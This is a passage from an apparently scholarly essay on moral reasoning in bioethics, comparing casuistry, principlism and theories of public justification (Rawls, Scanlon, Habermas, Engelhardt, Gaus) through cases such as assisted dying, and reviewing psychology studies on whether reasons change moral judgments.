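In *Equity and Principles*, Toulmin (1982) thought that public debate about abortion had suffered from the lack of this approach. Some people discussed it temperately and accepted that the balance of considerations shifts as a pregnancy advances. Others set an embryo's unqualified right to life against a woman's unqualified right to choose, which he thought guaranteed deadlock.

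Beauchamp objects that the facts of a case alone don't imply a verdict. Suppose one person will die without another's bone marrow. We can't conclude whether the other should donate until we add a value, such as that everyone ought to help others survive in this way. Likewise, the fact that Grace hasn't chosen her faith matters only if we think personal choice is what makes a refusal binding. Her parents may think belonging to a religious family matters just as much.

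He seems to be right about this, and Jonsen partly agrees. In a passage that Beauchamp quotes, Jonsen says that several maxims usually conflict in an interesting case, and that the casuist must decide which should prevail. That is close to balancing principles. The remaining difference is mostly one of emphasis, in that a casuist is more inclined to trust a judgment about a case when it conflicts with a principle.

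### The National Commission

The casuists' best evidence comes from the National Commission for the Protection of Human Subjects of Biomedical and Behavioral Research, which the U.S. Congress set up in 1974 after several scandals. One was the Tuskegee study, in which government researchers observed hundreds of Black men with syphilis without treating them. Jonsen was one of the Commission's eleven members, and Toulmin worked on its staff.

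Five of the members were scientists, and the other six included lawyers and theologians. One observer reportedly joked that they would decide matters of eternal principle by six votes to five. The members had to recommend when researchers could use children, prisoners and other vulnerable people as subjects.

Toulmin reports that the members of the National Commission for the Protection of Human Subjects came close to agreement in almost every case, as long as they took one kind of difficult case at a time and compared it with easier ones. They disagreed only when they explained their reasons, with Catholics appealing to Catholic principles and humanists to humanist ones. Toulmin concluded that they were surer of their particular judgments than of the principles that supposedly supported them. He came to suspect that people cite principles mainly to connect a moral conclusion with the rest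 of what they believe.

If he is right, a hospital ethics committee could agree that Grace should be given a blood transfusion after the crash, even if one member was thinking of the sanctity of life and another of the adult she might become.

Other recollections support some of this account. Beauchamp was also on the staff and drafted most of the Belmont Report, which set out the Commission's three general principles. In 2004 he told the U.S. Department of Health and Human Services that the members' discussions of that report would fill fewer than 100 pages of transcript. The Commission also finished its recommendations on children well before the Belmont Report, so its members could reach detailed conclusions before settling on a statement of principles.

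But they struggled to agree about children. Beauchamp (2006), in *Children and Clinical Research*, recalls that the Commission was stuck for about a year on how much risk researchers could impose on children who would not benefit. Strict limits would have stopped much paediatric research, to the detriment of children who fell ill later, but if the limits were too loose, scientists could use children for other people's benefit without their consent.

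Nine of the eleven members eventually accepted such research on three conditions. The risk had to be only slightly more than minimal, the procedures had to resemble ones the children had already experienced, and the research had to be likely to yield important knowledge about the children's disorder or condition. The other two members dissented, and one of them, the lawyer Robert Turtle, complained that the majority's rationale was "strictly utilitarian" and would burden children who were already disadvantaged by illness. Beauchamp agrees that the majority relied heavily on the benefit to the public, though not on that alone.

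Toulmin never claimed that the members were unanimous, and with two dissents in eleven, they still largely agreed. But Turtle's objection to the majority's reasons led him to reject their recommendation. Beauchamp also says the transcripts show that the members worried throughout their work about how easily researchers could justify experiments as useful to society. This suggests that principles affected their decisions and weren't just added afterwards.

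Jonsen describes another difficulty in HHS's *Interview with Dr. Albert Jonsen* (2004). The Commission nearly reached a dead end over urgent research, such as work on preventing polio, that might pose more than minimal risk to children without benefiting them directly. It decided that any answer would have to wait for the details of an actual emergency. A casuist may think this wise, but comparing cases had not produced an answer.

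The witnesses disagree about how much the clear cases helped. Toulmin told HHS that Tuskegee gave the members an undoubted wrong to compare harder cases with. Beauchamp thought everyone had it in mind as a warning, but doubted that it helped them decide much about children or prisoners. Faulty memory may partly explain the disagreement. When the interviewer asked about Tuskegee, Toulmin described experiments in which doctors injected patients with cancerous material, which is not what happened there.

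Both sides have a stake in this dispute. Toulmin said that he and Jonsen wrote their book on casuistry as a result of their time with the Commission. Beauchamp was on its staff while working on the first edition of his book with Childress, according to Bioethics Today's *A Tribute to Tom L. Beauchamp*. The Institute of Medicine's *Public Moral Discourse* (1995) takes a middle position, that ethics commissions reason in basically the same way as moral philosophers, once we properly understand what philosophers do.

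The evidence therefore suggests that people with different principles can often agree on cases, but it doesn't show that their principles made no difference to what they agreed on. The Commission was also unusually well placed to reach agreement, because its members worked together for four years and were making rules for other people's research. Grace's parents might meet an ethics committee for only an hour, and the decision would be about their own daughter.

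### Where the clear cases come from

Critics suspect that casuists get their clear cases from local opinion. Beauchamp warns that casuists have few ways to guard against prejudice in the conventions they inherit. He also mentions that casuistry declined after 1650, when people increasingly saw that its practitioners could justify opposite conclusions about the same case.

Some medical judgments that once seemed clear now look wrong. In 1803, the English physician Thomas Percival wrote that when the truth might kill a patient, the patient's right to hear it is "suspended, and even annihilated". Most doctors today would give far more weight to a patient's right to know. The diabetic girl's case isn't clear to everybody either, since many American states have exempted parents who rely on prayer from some child-neglect laws. Members of Grace's parents' congregation might start instead from the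 story of a family they admire for keeping their faith under pressure.

Toulmin's own history of Roman law strengthens the objection. For about three hundred years, he explains, priests known as pontiffs settled disputes in Rome without citing any general rules. This worked because the city was small, its people shared one tradition, and they trusted the pontiffs. Rome came to need rules as it grew, appointed more judges and began to govern foreign peoples with their own customs. Toulmin accepts that modern societies are more like the empire than the small city. Grace's doctors and parents don't share a tradition, and the Romans found that they couldn't rely on judgment alone in that situation.

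A casuist can answer that clear cases are open to revision. Percival's deception looks less benevolent if we compare it with a lawyer who hides a lost case from his client to spare the man's heart. The other two methods are also vulnerable to local opinion. Beauchamp says that the norms of common morality rest on social conventions and historical traditions, and that traditional medical ethics neglected autonomy and justice. Allegri tests moral theories against our considered judgments, which we also learned from others. Whichever method they use, people who want to correct local opinion need to hear from those who don't share it.

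Some clear cases are hardly local: almost everyone thinks it is wrong to torture a child for fun. But less disputable cases usually help less with hard ones, and the torture case doesn't help anyone decide about a 2% risk during an operation. John Arras's *Getting Down to Cases* also raises concerns about how casuists pick out the morally significant cases and deal with indeterminacy.

### Adding a burden of giving reasons

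All three methods help people find and compare reasons, but none settles which side should prevail when the comparison is inconclusive. Ross and Beauchamp come closest, because they require anyone who sets aside a duty to point to a weightier one. In Grace's case, however, both sides would set aside a duty, since the doctors would override her parents' authority and her parents would put her life at risk.

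Ho's default principle puts the burden on one side. After the crash, the doctors want to give Grace blood and her parents want them not to, so by his definitions the parents must give a compelling reason. But, as with Neil's music and Ruth's sleep, the parents could escape the burden by saying that they want to raise their daughter in their faith and the doctors are stopping them.

A more principled version would require whoever wants to do something to Grace's body to justify it. Her doctors could easily do this after the crash by pointing out that she will otherwise die. For the operation, the surgeon would have to explain why she won't rule out a transfusion. If her explanation left everyone in doubt, the parents' refusal would stand. People who reject Ho's derivation might still adopt such a rule, because it makes clear who has to give reasons and what happens if those reasons don't settle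 the question.

But Ho has no account of how reasons weigh against each other, so he can't say whether a 2% risk of death is a compelling reason to refuse the parents' condition. The surgeon would have to argue that it is, and about the best she could do is compare that risk with the risks she lets other parents take.

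## Agreement among people with different moral outlooks

In 1997 the U.S. Supreme Court unanimously rejected the claim that terminally ill patients have a constitutional right to a doctor's help in dying. Six philosophers had sent the justices a joint brief defending that right. The six included Robert Nozick, who was famous for defending a minimal state, and John Rawls, who was famous for arguing that inequalities must benefit the worst off. They would have disagreed about most tax policy, but both thought that people should make a decision this personal for themselves.

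The six philosophers found a conclusion they could all support without agreeing on a theory behind it. People who can't agree how to weigh their principles might hope to do the same. Several thinkers have tried to work out what people with different moral outlooks must share before they can justify a decision to each other, how they would reach such a decision, and what they should do if they fail.

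Suppose a legislature is debating a bill to let doctors help terminally ill patients die. Joel has cancer and wants this option. Teresa, a legislator, believes that life belongs to God and that nobody may deliberately end it. Under Ho's default principle, Joel and a willing doctor may go ahead unless Teresa gives a compelling reason why they may not.

### Agreeing on the result

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein (1994), in *Political Conflict and Legal Agreement*, describes what he calls incompletely theorized agreements, in which people accept a conclusion without agreeing on the general theory behind it. They may agree on a broad principle but not on what it implies, as when people who all condemn murder disagree about abortion. They may also agree on a mid-level principle, such as a ban on racial discrimination by the state, but disagree about why it is right and whether it rules out affirmative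 action. Sunstein is most interested in judges who agree on who should win a case, and on a fairly specific reason, without agreeing on any deeper justification.

Joel and Teresa's legislature could reach this last kind of agreement about pain relief. Suppose a dose of morphine large enough to control a patient's pain might also shorten his life. A Catholic can support a rule allowing the dose because the doctor doesn't intend the death, a utilitarian because the dose reduces suffering, and a libertarian because the patient asked for it. They can pass the rule without deciding which of them is right.

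Sunstein's best example is the United States Sentencing Commission, whose seven members had to write guidelines for punishing federal crimes. Some people urged them to rank crimes by how much punishment each deserved, but the members disagreed about the ranking. Others urged them to choose the sentences that would best deter crime, but nobody had evidence linking small differences in punishment to differences in crime. So the Commission started from the average sentences judges had been imposing, and gave specific reasons wherever it departed from them.

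Sunstein (1995), in *Incompletely Theorized Agreements*, suggests that people who disagree about an abstract claim should move to something more particular, and become more theoretical only when they can't decide the case otherwise. Judges who still disagree can vote. Sunstein thinks the losers then "lose a decision, but not the world", because the court hasn't declared their deepest convictions false.

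He admits that such an agreement can be unjust, and that the Commission may have built ignorance or prejudice into its guidelines. The Commission averaged past sentences, and the people serving them had no seat on it. If judges had punished some crimes too harshly because they despised the people who typically committed them, the average would preserve the mistake.

Sunstein replies that he defends only a presumption in favour of silence about foundations. Judges may challenge a firm belief that rests on a clear error or denies the basic dignity of all human beings. He also thinks that ambitious theories belong in democratic politics, and says that they played a role in the Civil War and the women's movement. This is a good answer for judges, who can leave the deeper argument to somebody else. Joel and Teresa's legislature can't do the same, because it is where Sunstein would send that argument.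 And people who have agreed not to discuss foundations are less likely to notice that their agreement is unjust.

### Agreeing on basic political principles

Sunstein hopes that people who disagree about principles can agree on cases, while Rawls was more interested in agreement on principles. In *Political Liberalism* (1993), he assumed that free people who reason well will go on disagreeing about religion and morality. He thought they could still share a political conception of justice, a limited set of principles for society's main institutions based on the idea that citizens are free and equal. A Catholic, a Kantian and a utilitarian could each find grounds for it in their own outlook. Rawls called this kind of agreement an overlapping consensus.

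When two churches share an overlapping consensus on toleration, each thinks that toleration is right. This is more than a truce, in which they tolerate each other only because neither can win, and which will end when one becomes strong enough.

Rawls also limited the arguments that citizens and officials should rely on when they use political power over each other. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Reason*, these limits apply to the constitution, basic rights and the distribution of important resources such as income. On such questions, people should give reasons they sincerely believe other citizens could reasonably accept. On other questions, they may vote according to their wider convictions. Critics doubt that anyone can separate the two kinds of question, since almost everything a government does affects somebody's liberties or resources.

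If the bill concerns a basic right, Teresa can't rest her case on God's ownership of life. She could argue that ill and disabled people may feel pressure to die to spare their families, a danger an atheist can take just as seriously. Rawls allowed her to speak about her faith, provided she also gave a public reason in due course.

Public reason narrows the range of arguments Joel and Teresa can use, but they could both keep to it and still weigh his freedom against other patients' safety differently. Rawls thought that citizens in this position should settle the question by voting for the balance of political values they sincerely consider most reasonable, and that the losers should accept the result as legitimate law, though they may still think it mistaken.

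### Principles that nobody could reasonably reject

T. M. Scanlon also signed the philosophers' brief. In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), he argued that an act is wrong if any set of principles that nobody could reasonably reject would forbid it. People who use this test must all want to be able to justify their conduct to one another, but they don't otherwise have to want the same things or follow the same religion.

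To apply the test, we ask how badly a principle would affect each person living under it, and whether an alternative would affect anybody worse. In Scanlon's best-known example, Jones is trapped under equipment in a television station and getting painful electric shocks. The staff can free him only by interrupting a World Cup broadcast for fifteen minutes. A utilitarian might leave him there if enough people were watching. Scanlon thought the viewers can't combine their complaints. Each would miss only fifteen minutes of football, so none could reasonably reject a principle that requires the staff to rescue Jones.

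Joel can object to a ban because it would leave him in pain for weeks. A frail widow whose children want her house can object to a law with no safeguards. Under Scanlon's method, the legislature would look for a rule that leaves neither of them with a serious complaint, perhaps one that requires a waiting period and a second doctor. Teresa's objection is harder to accommodate because she isn't complaining about what the law would do to her. Scanlon thought impersonal values could give people reasons for action, but he didn't count them as grounds for rejecting a principle.

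Some critics call the test circular, since we seem to need to know what is right before we can tell which objections are reasonable. Jones's case suggests otherwise, because we can see that electric shocks are worse than missing part of a match before deciding what the staff ought to do. But if Joel and the widow have complaints of similar strength, people will disagree about whose is stronger, and therefore about which principles anyone could reasonably reject. Scanlon has no further procedure for settling that disagreement.

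### Norms that everyone affected could accept

One person can apply Scanlon's test alone, but the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas wanted people to talk to each other. He held that a moral norm is valid only if everyone concerned could freely accept the effects that following it would foreseeably have on their interests and values. To find out whether they could, people need a discussion that includes everyone affected, gives them equal standing and puts no pressure on any of them. The legislature would have to hear from patients, disabled people and the nurses who would be in the room.

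If the participants can't agree, they haven't shown that the norm is valid. Agreement on assisted dying, for example, could take generations. Habermas allowed participants to decide by majority vote in the meantime, as long as the minority can keep trying to change the majority's mind.

Teresa may also deny that any agreement could make the bill right. *The Moral Authority of Consensus* describes the view that some principles hold independently of context, whether they come from religion, natural law or human rights. Habermas could answer that he asks what people could accept in fair conditions, not just what they accept now. But Teresa thinks that God's commands would bind people even then.

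Habermas defended his principle much as Ho defends his. He claimed that anyone who seriously argues about a moral norm already presupposes the principle, and so can't reject it without contradiction. Ho also starts from the decision to settle disputes by reasons, but arrives at a different rule. If the argument about assisted dying is inconclusive, Ho's rule allows Joel to act, while on Habermas's view neither a norm permitting assisted dying nor one forbidding it has been shown to be valid.

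The decision to argue probably commits people to some rules. Someone who threatens her opponent, or refuses to listen to him, isn't really trying to settle the matter by reasons. But rules about what people may do when they fail to agree seem to need a further moral premise. Ho and Habermas differ over these rules, and if the decision to argue fixed them, we would expect philosophers who examined that decision to find the same ones.

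### Permission among moral strangers

H. Tristram Engelhardt, a physician and philosopher, drew a third rule from the same starting point. He was an Orthodox Christian and believed in moral truth, but he denied that secular argument could establish it. He used the term "moral strangers" for people who share too few moral premises to settle their disputes by argument and recognise no common moral authority.

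Engelhardt (2005), in *Global Bioethics*, argues that moral strangers disagree about their basic premises and about what counts as evidence for a moral claim. Even if they recognised the same values, they might rank them differently. Anyone who tries to prove one morality to the others must therefore assume premises the others reject, argue in a circle, or give reasons forever. Ho makes a similar point about choosing between ethical theories, but Engelhardt applies it to every moral claim with content, including the specific shared beliefs that Ho relies on.

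Engelhardt also distrusts committees that report a consensus, because whoever appoints a committee has a reason to choose people who will agree. A commission of communists, socialists, free-market advocates and libertarians would never finish a report on health care funding. He offers his own book as a contrast. Its twelve contributors met in Texas, Italy and Ireland between 2001 and 2004, and their discussions were friendly, but they reached no substantive moral consensus. Their failure to agree is weaker evidence than he suggests, because an organiser can choose people who will disagree as easily as people who will agree.

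Engelhardt concludes that moral strangers can justify what they do to each other only by getting permission. They can make contracts, trade, and run a government with limited powers. They need to share only a willingness to deal with each other by consent, and if they can't agree, they leave each other alone. Joel and a willing doctor may go ahead, and Teresa may condemn them and refuse to take part.

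### Permission and the default principle

Both Ho and Engelhardt would let Joel go ahead if Teresa can offer only her faith. Their rules differ more in other disputes. Applied to some cases from earlier sections, they would give roughly these answers:

| Dispute | Ho's default principle | Engelhardt's principle of permission |
|---|---|---|
| The partner wants the woman to continue the pregnancy | She may end it unless he gives a compelling reason | She may end it unless she really gave him authority over the decision |
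| Ruth wants Neil to turn down his music | He may carry on unless she gives a compelling reason | He may not impose on her or her property without her permission |
| Helen and Omar need the same liver | No answer | Whoever has the right to dispose of the liver decides, on agreed terms |

Under Ho's principle, a good enough reason can justify stopping someone who never agreed to be stopped. Engelhardt requires the person's own permission, except in defence against people who use force first. So if Teresa could prove that legal assisted dying would lead to the deaths of many frightened widows, Ho could let her stop Joel, but Engelhardt would have to ask whether Joel had wronged any of the widows.

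Ho's rule favours whoever wants to act, so Neil and Ruth can each try to gain the advantage by redescribing the evening so that they are the one who wants to act. This doesn't matter under Engelhardt's rule, which protects people from what others do to them. But to apply his rule to the music, we have to know whether sound entering Ruth's bedroom uses her property. That requires an account of what belongs to whom, which moral strangers can also disagree about.

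How much Ho's default principle differs from Engelhardt's principle of permission depends on how many moral beliefs people share. If Engelhardt is right that nobody can win an argument with a stranger by giving substantive moral reasons, then nobody who wants to restrict another person will ever meet Ho's burden, and the two principles will work in much the same way. Ho is more hopeful that people can settle disagreements with only a few shared beliefs. Some bioethicists use the term "moral acquaintances" for people who share some moral beliefs but not a whole outlook, which seems to describe most colleagues and neighbours better than "strangers" does.

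Engelhardt had as much trouble as Ho in showing that his rule binds everyone. In *The Foundations of Bioethics*, he argued that people who want to resolve moral disputes peaceably must respect each other's freedom, but he denied assuming that peace is valuable. Without that assumption, it is unclear what he could say to someone who would rather impose the truth by force. In later work he described his approach more modestly, as an arrangement that people might be willing to live with for now, and Ho could do the same.

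A person can also give permission because he has no good alternative. *Moral vulnerability among moral strangers* objects that in very unequal societies, an ethics based only on permission can expose people to exploitation and exclusion. For example, a man who sells a kidney to pay a debt has agreed to the operation. Engelhardt could reply that a ban would leave the man with the debt and one fewer way to pay it. That is sometimes true, but the default principle at least lets us argue that the man's desperation is a reason to restrict the buyer.

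### Resting recommendations on a consensus

Hospitals in the United States don't follow the principle of permission. The American Society for Bioethics and Humanities tells ethics consultants to help people agree on one of the ethically acceptable options. It recommends identifying those options by asking for the patient's informed consent or, if she can't give it, by relying on her advance directive, a surrogate or her best interests. Engelhardt complained that this model depends on moral claims that nobody can justify to people who reject them.

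In *Defending Secular Clinical Ethics Expertise From an Engelhardt-Inspired Sense of Theoretical Crisis* (*Theoretical Medicine and Bioethics*, 2022), Abram Brummett replies that consultants can offer justified recommendations based on the positions the society endorses. He attacks both Engelhardt's scepticism and the alternative Engelhardt offers.

The alternative has more moral content than Engelhardt claimed. Before a patient can permit anything, somebody has to decide which treatments are worth offering, whether she can make the decision, and who speaks for her if she can't. A newborn can't give permission. In *Secular Clinical Ethicists Should Not Be Neutral Toward All Religious Beliefs*, Brummett argues that even a largely procedural ethics needs some moral and metaphysical commitments to justify overriding parents like Grace's, who refuse treatment for a child on religious grounds.

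Engelhardt also sets a very high standard for justification. If a claim is unjustified whenever an opponent can ask for another reason, few claims in any field are justified, and Engelhardt's own theory of justification may be unjustified too. One can instead justify a moral position through reflective equilibrium. Engelhardt would answer that scientists can compare how well their theories predict events, while people with different moralities describe the same event differently. One observer would call Joel's death a mercy, and another would call it a killing. This difference shows that moral justification is harder than scientific justification, but it doesn't show that moral justification is impossible.

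In an earlier reply to two of Engelhardt's defenders, *Affirming the existence and legitimacy of secular bioethical consensus*, Brummett argues that the consensus is morally justified, but concedes that this is not because it uses only principles that everybody shares. He also thinks the profession should form it through a more systematic and inclusive process. A consultant can therefore tell Teresa that a recommendation has good support, but not that she is already committed to it. For her, the consensus is in much the same position as an ethical theory she rejects.

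In a passage that Shea quotes, Engelhardt says that the norms of ethics consultation have legal rather than moral force, so breaking them is wrong only in that it carries a penalty. Jonathan Moreno traces these norms to the political values of a liberal society. If Moreno is right, Teresa might accept a hospital's policy as she accepts an election result, without thinking it morally correct.

### Who counts as reasonable

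Rawls required that laws be acceptable to reasonable people, not to everyone. He meant, roughly, people who want to cooperate on fair terms and accept that others can reason well and still disagree with them. The philosopher Rach Cosker-Rowland observes that such people are already inclined towards liberalism, so it is not very surprising that they can accept liberal principles.

A footnote in *Political Liberalism* shows how the word "reasonable" can end an argument too early. Rawls wrote that any reasonable balance of political values would give a woman a qualified right to end a pregnancy in the first three months. If the partner in Ho's example weighs respect for human life more heavily, the footnote implies that he is unreasonable without showing where he went wrong. Rawls later said that he had been expressing an opinion, which is not an argument.

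In *The Idea of Public Reason Revisited*, Rawls said that political liberalism "does not engage" people who want to win the world for the whole truth. Jonathan Quong defends this narrower ambition. He thinks public justification should show that people who already see society as a fair system of cooperation between free and equal citizens can hold a consistent set of principles. That is worth showing, and Teresa may well see society this way, since she can oppose the bill and still believe in democracy. But accepting this aim means giving up on settling disputes with people who don't.

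Vallier (2022) explains in *The Social Philosophy of Gerald Gaus* that Gaus thought people could disagree about justice as deeply as about the good life. To include more people, Gaus therefore let them accept the same rule for different reasons. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Justification* compares this to a trade between someone who wants bananas and someone who wants apples. Each has a reason to trade without needing to share the other's.

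However, if everyone must have a sufficient reason to accept a law, almost anyone with a sufficient reason against it can block it, and few laws might survive. Gaus replied that people usually prefer a rule they consider second best to having no rule. This is convincing for contracts or traffic but less so for assisted dying, because Gaus, like Ho, started from a presumption of liberty. If the legislature fails to agree on any restriction, Joel gets what he wants, so he has little reason to accept one, while Teresa would accept almost any restriction rather than none.

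### The burden on religious citizens

Public reason may be harder for Teresa to follow than for her secular colleagues. The rule formally treats religious and secular outlooks alike, since a utilitarian legislator also has to leave her theory out of the debate. But the utilitarian can easily say that the bill would reduce suffering, which most people already accept as a reason. Teresa can't restate God's ownership of life in terms that an atheist would accept. If she argues only about the risk to frail patients, she leaves out the reason that matters most to her. Some critics say that this forces religious people to separate their political lives from their faith.

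Rawls lets people use religious arguments alongside public ones, which reduces the burden. But this doesn't help Teresa if she thinks assisted dying would be wrong even with safeguards that worked perfectly.

Gaus's approach gives Teresa's faith more influence, since her reasons for accepting or rejecting a law can be religious. A Catholic doctor could cite her faith against a law that forced her to help patients die. But Teresa can't use hers to justify stopping Joel, because he has no reason of his own to accept it. Religious reasons can therefore protect believers from coercion but can't justify coercing anybody else. Ho's default principle has a similar effect when someone can offer only a religious reason for imposing a restriction.

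Teresa may find this inadequate, since she is trying to protect Joel's life, not her own conscience. The best reply is that a rule allowing her to impose her faith on Joel would also allow a different majority to impose its faith on her. That gives her a good reason to accept the limit in most disputes, though perhaps not in one where she believes lives are at stake.

Even the protection for conscience needs limits. A patient in a remote town may have only one doctor, and she may object to the treatment he needs. Brummett and Eberl (2024), in *The reasonable content of conscience in public bioethics*, argue that public reason has enough moral content to determine when clinicians may refuse to provide treatment. If they are right, public reason can do more than exclude arguments, but those who apply it will have to tell some religious doctors that their reasons for refusing aren't good enough.

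### Applying the demand to itself

On one view, a coercive law is legitimate only if every reasonable person has sufficient reason to accept it. Many reasonable people reject this requirement. Some think the state should promote what is truly good, whether or not everyone can see that it is good. The philosopher Steven Wall argued that the requirement therefore defeats itself, because it doesn't meet the standard it sets for laws.

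Some defenders try to show that their version meets the standard, usually by counting as reasonable only people who would accept it. That brings back the worry about the word "reasonable". Others, including Gaus, reply that the requirement is a moral principle about coercive laws and not itself a coercive law, so it doesn't have to meet the standard. *Convergence liberalism and the problem of disagreement concerning public justification* similarly holds that we should follow the correct view of public justification even if some citizens don't think it has been satisfied.

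This second reply avoids the contradiction, but it makes the requirement one more moral claim that its defenders consider true and others reject. Teresa can fairly ask why they may rely on a disputed moral truth when she may not. They can answer that they rely on theirs to stop people from coercing each other, while she would rely on hers to coerce Joel. This answer works well if the law would only stop Joel from doing as he wishes with his own life, but less well if he wants a public hospital to help him and Teresa has to pay for it through her taxes.

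## Evidence on whether reasons change moral judgments

Joel and Teresa could argue about assisted dying for years without either changing their mind. If most moral arguments go like that, Ho's method won't settle many disputes, even if his rules for arguing are sound. Psychologists have studied whether they do, and their results seem to conflict partly because they asked different questions. Some asked whether people reach their moral judgments by reasoning, some whether reasons from somebody else change those judgments, and some whether opponents who exchange reasons end up closer together.

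Evidence on whether reasons change moral judgments affects how much people can expect to achieve by giving reasons, but it can't show which judgments are justified. Someone who recoils at the sight of a man beating a dog judges correctly without any reasoning. A clever lawyer can talk a jury out of a correct verdict, and opponents can come to agree and both be wrong.

### Judging first and reasoning afterwards

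In "The Emotional Dog and its Rational Tail" (2001), the psychologist Jonathan Haidt argued that moral judgments mostly come from quick intuitions, and that people usually reason afterwards to defend what they already think. Ho suspects that people who invoke an ethical theory have often made up their minds beforehand, and cites Haidt in support. But Haidt's claim is also a problem for Ho, because it applies to all moral reasons, not just theories.

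Haidt's best-known evidence comes from people's responses to a story about Julie and Mark, an adult brother and sister who sleep together once while on holiday. They use two forms of contraception, keep it secret and feel closer afterwards. Haidt and his colleagues asked people whether this was all right, and an interviewer challenged those who said no. If they mentioned birth defects, he pointed to the contraception, and if they said the siblings would get hurt, he said that no harm was done. The share who approved rose from 20% at first to 32% by the end. Many of the others eventually said they knew it was wrong but couldn't explain why, which Haidt called moral dumbfounding.

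Royzman, Kim and Leeman (2015) reply in *The curious tale of Julie and Mark* that most of these people had reasons, but the interviewer wouldn't accept them. They asked 24 students whether the story was believable. The students largely accepted that the siblings would keep the secret, but tended not to believe that the night would be harmless. A participant who has twice been told that there was no harm may stop mentioning harm out of politeness, without having changed her mind. Other participants may think incest is wrong in itself, so no fact about its consequences would answer their objection.

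In another study, Royzman and colleagues manoeuvred participants into showing all the usual signs of dumbfounding, but the participants later took these back. After accounting for participants' beliefs about harm and moral norms, the researchers estimated that almost nobody was dumbfounded. Stanley, Yin and Sinnott-Armstrong (2019), in *A reason-based explanation for moral dumbfounding*, also trace these judgments to reasons. One such reason could be risk, just as most of us would condemn a drunk driver who got home without hitting anyone.

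That estimate may be too low. Royzman's team left out anyone who endorsed a reason based on harm or norms, but McHugh, McGann and colleagues (2020), in *Reasons or rationalizations*, argue that endorsing a reason isn't enough to show that a person's judgment was based on it. Someone who reads that incest breaks a moral norm may well agree, even if she had never thought of it before. *Moral Dumbfounding*, a set of lecture notes, adds that Royzman's team did find one person who met their strict criteria for dumbfounding, and that other researchers replicated the effect in 2017. Some people probably do hold moral judgments they can't support, but far fewer than the 68% who still disapproved in Haidt's interviews.

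*Thinking About Reasons for One’s Choices Increases Sensitivity to Moral Norms* reports that thinking about reasons affects how people judge moral dilemmas. This suggests that reasons are not only afterthoughts, because if they were, thinking about them should make little difference to what people decide.

Ho can accept much of what Haidt says. Ho's view requires people to justify their moral judgments when they want to stop someone, whether or not they reached those judgments by reasoning. If a woman immediately condemns Julie and Mark but can't say why, the default principle lets the siblings do as they like. The people who kept disapproving didn't necessarily reject that principle, since one can think an act is wrong without claiming a right to prevent it.

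### Hearing the other side's reasons

In *Reasons probably won't change your mind*, Stanley, Dougherty and colleagues (2018) tested whether reasons lead people to revise a moral decision. Participants chose between two options in a dilemma, evaluated reasons for their choice, for the other option, or for both, and then chose again. People who saw only opposing reasons changed their decision more often than people who saw only supporting ones, but the difference was consistently small. Whichever reasons they read, people were more likely to keep their first decision than change it, and that decision predicted the final one much better than the reasons did.

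Part of the explanation is that participants rated the reasons on their own side more favourably. Biased people would do this, but so would people who chose an option because they already found the reasons for it stronger. Stanley and colleagues favour bias as the explanation and call the evaluation "motivated". They found the same pattern whatever strategy participants said they had used to make their initial choice.

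People also change their moral judgments without being given a reason. *How Stable are Moral Judgments?* reports a study in which people judged the same dilemmas three times. Those who changed their answer between the first and second times were more likely than others to change it again by the third. Few of the changes came from people who said they had thought more about a dilemma or discussed it with someone. Someone who changes her mind after hearing an argument might therefore have done so anyway, so researchers need a comparison group to tell whether the argument had an effect.

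### A single counterexample

Horne, Powell and Hummel (2015), in *A Single Counterexample Leads to Moral Belief Revision*, used such a group and found a larger effect. They recruited 195 people online. Some read about a surgeon who could save five dying patients by killing one person for his organs, and judged whether he should. Nearly everyone who considers this case says no. The others read a control story. All then rated how far they agreed that, when lives are at stake, one should always do whatever will save the most people.

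The people who had considered the surgeon agreed with this principle less. About six hours later, 67 people rated it again. Among them, the groups differed by 0.79 standard deviations immediately after the story and 0.59 after the delay. A difference of 0.79 means roughly that the average person who had read about the surgeon rated the principle lower than 79% of the control group did. Hiding the rating among unrelated questions and using a slider with no numbers made it hard for people to simply repeat their earlier answer.

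These people noticed for themselves, without being given an argument, that their verdict on the surgeon didn't fit the principle. Horne and colleagues think this is why it worked, because people tend to reject or distort outside evidence against their beliefs but find it harder to dismiss a conflict among those beliefs. An argument by parity relies on the same kind of conflict, but people can resolve it by changing either belief. A convinced utilitarian would say that these people should have kept the principle and changed their verdict on the surgeon.

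### Teaching students about meat

Ratings on a slider don't show that anyone would act differently, so Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer (2020), in *Do ethics classes influence student behavior?*, looked at what students bought for lunch. Peter Singer, whose argument about the drowning child has persuaded many people to give to charity, expected the classes to have an effect, as did Bradford Cokelet. Eric Schwitzgebel did not, because in his earlier research professional ethicists had behaved no better than other professors.

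"Do Ethics Classes Influence Student Behavior?" (2020) reports a study of 1,143 students in four philosophy courses at a Californian university. About half read an article by James Rachels against eating factory-farmed meat and discussed it for 50 minutes. The rest did the same with an article by Peter Singer on giving to charity. Afterwards, 43% of the meat group agreed that eating factory-farmed meat is unethical, compared with 29% of the charity group. The meat group also went on to buy less meat, according to 13,642 campus food receipts for 495 of the students.

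However, all the teaching assistants who led the meat discussions were vegetarians who had volunteered for the topic, and students could watch a film with footage from factory farms. The students may have responded to their teachers or to the film more than to Rachels's argument. The groups did not differ in another test, in which students received a $10 voucher for a campus restaurant. In each group, 18 students used it to buy a vegetarian or vegan item, about 10% of those who redeemed it.

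Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer (2023), in *Students Eat Less Meat After Studying Meat Ethics*, tried to separate these influences. This time all 730 students discussed Rachels's article, mostly with teaching assistants who ate meat, and only about half saw the film. Agreement that eating factory-farmed meat is unethical rose from 37% to 54% (0.43 standard deviations), and it rose at least as much among students who didn't see the film as among those who did. Students whose assistants ate meat also changed their views and purchases.

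The table gives the percentage of purchases of at least $4.99, roughly the price of a meal, that contained meat in the two studies.

| Group | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 2017, discussed meat | 52% | 45% |
| 2017, discussed charity | 52% | 52% |
| 2019, discussed meat and saw the film | 51% | 37% |
| 2019, discussed meat without the film | 50% | 47% |
| 2019, took none of the courses | 52% | 53% |

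The fall from 50% to 47% could easily be chance. When the researchers included snacks and other small purchases, the share with meat fell from 30% to 25% among students who hadn't seen the film, a drop that was barely statistically significant. They had usable receipts for only 113 of the students in these courses. Reading and discussion changed what students thought, but it is less certain that they changed what students ate without the film.

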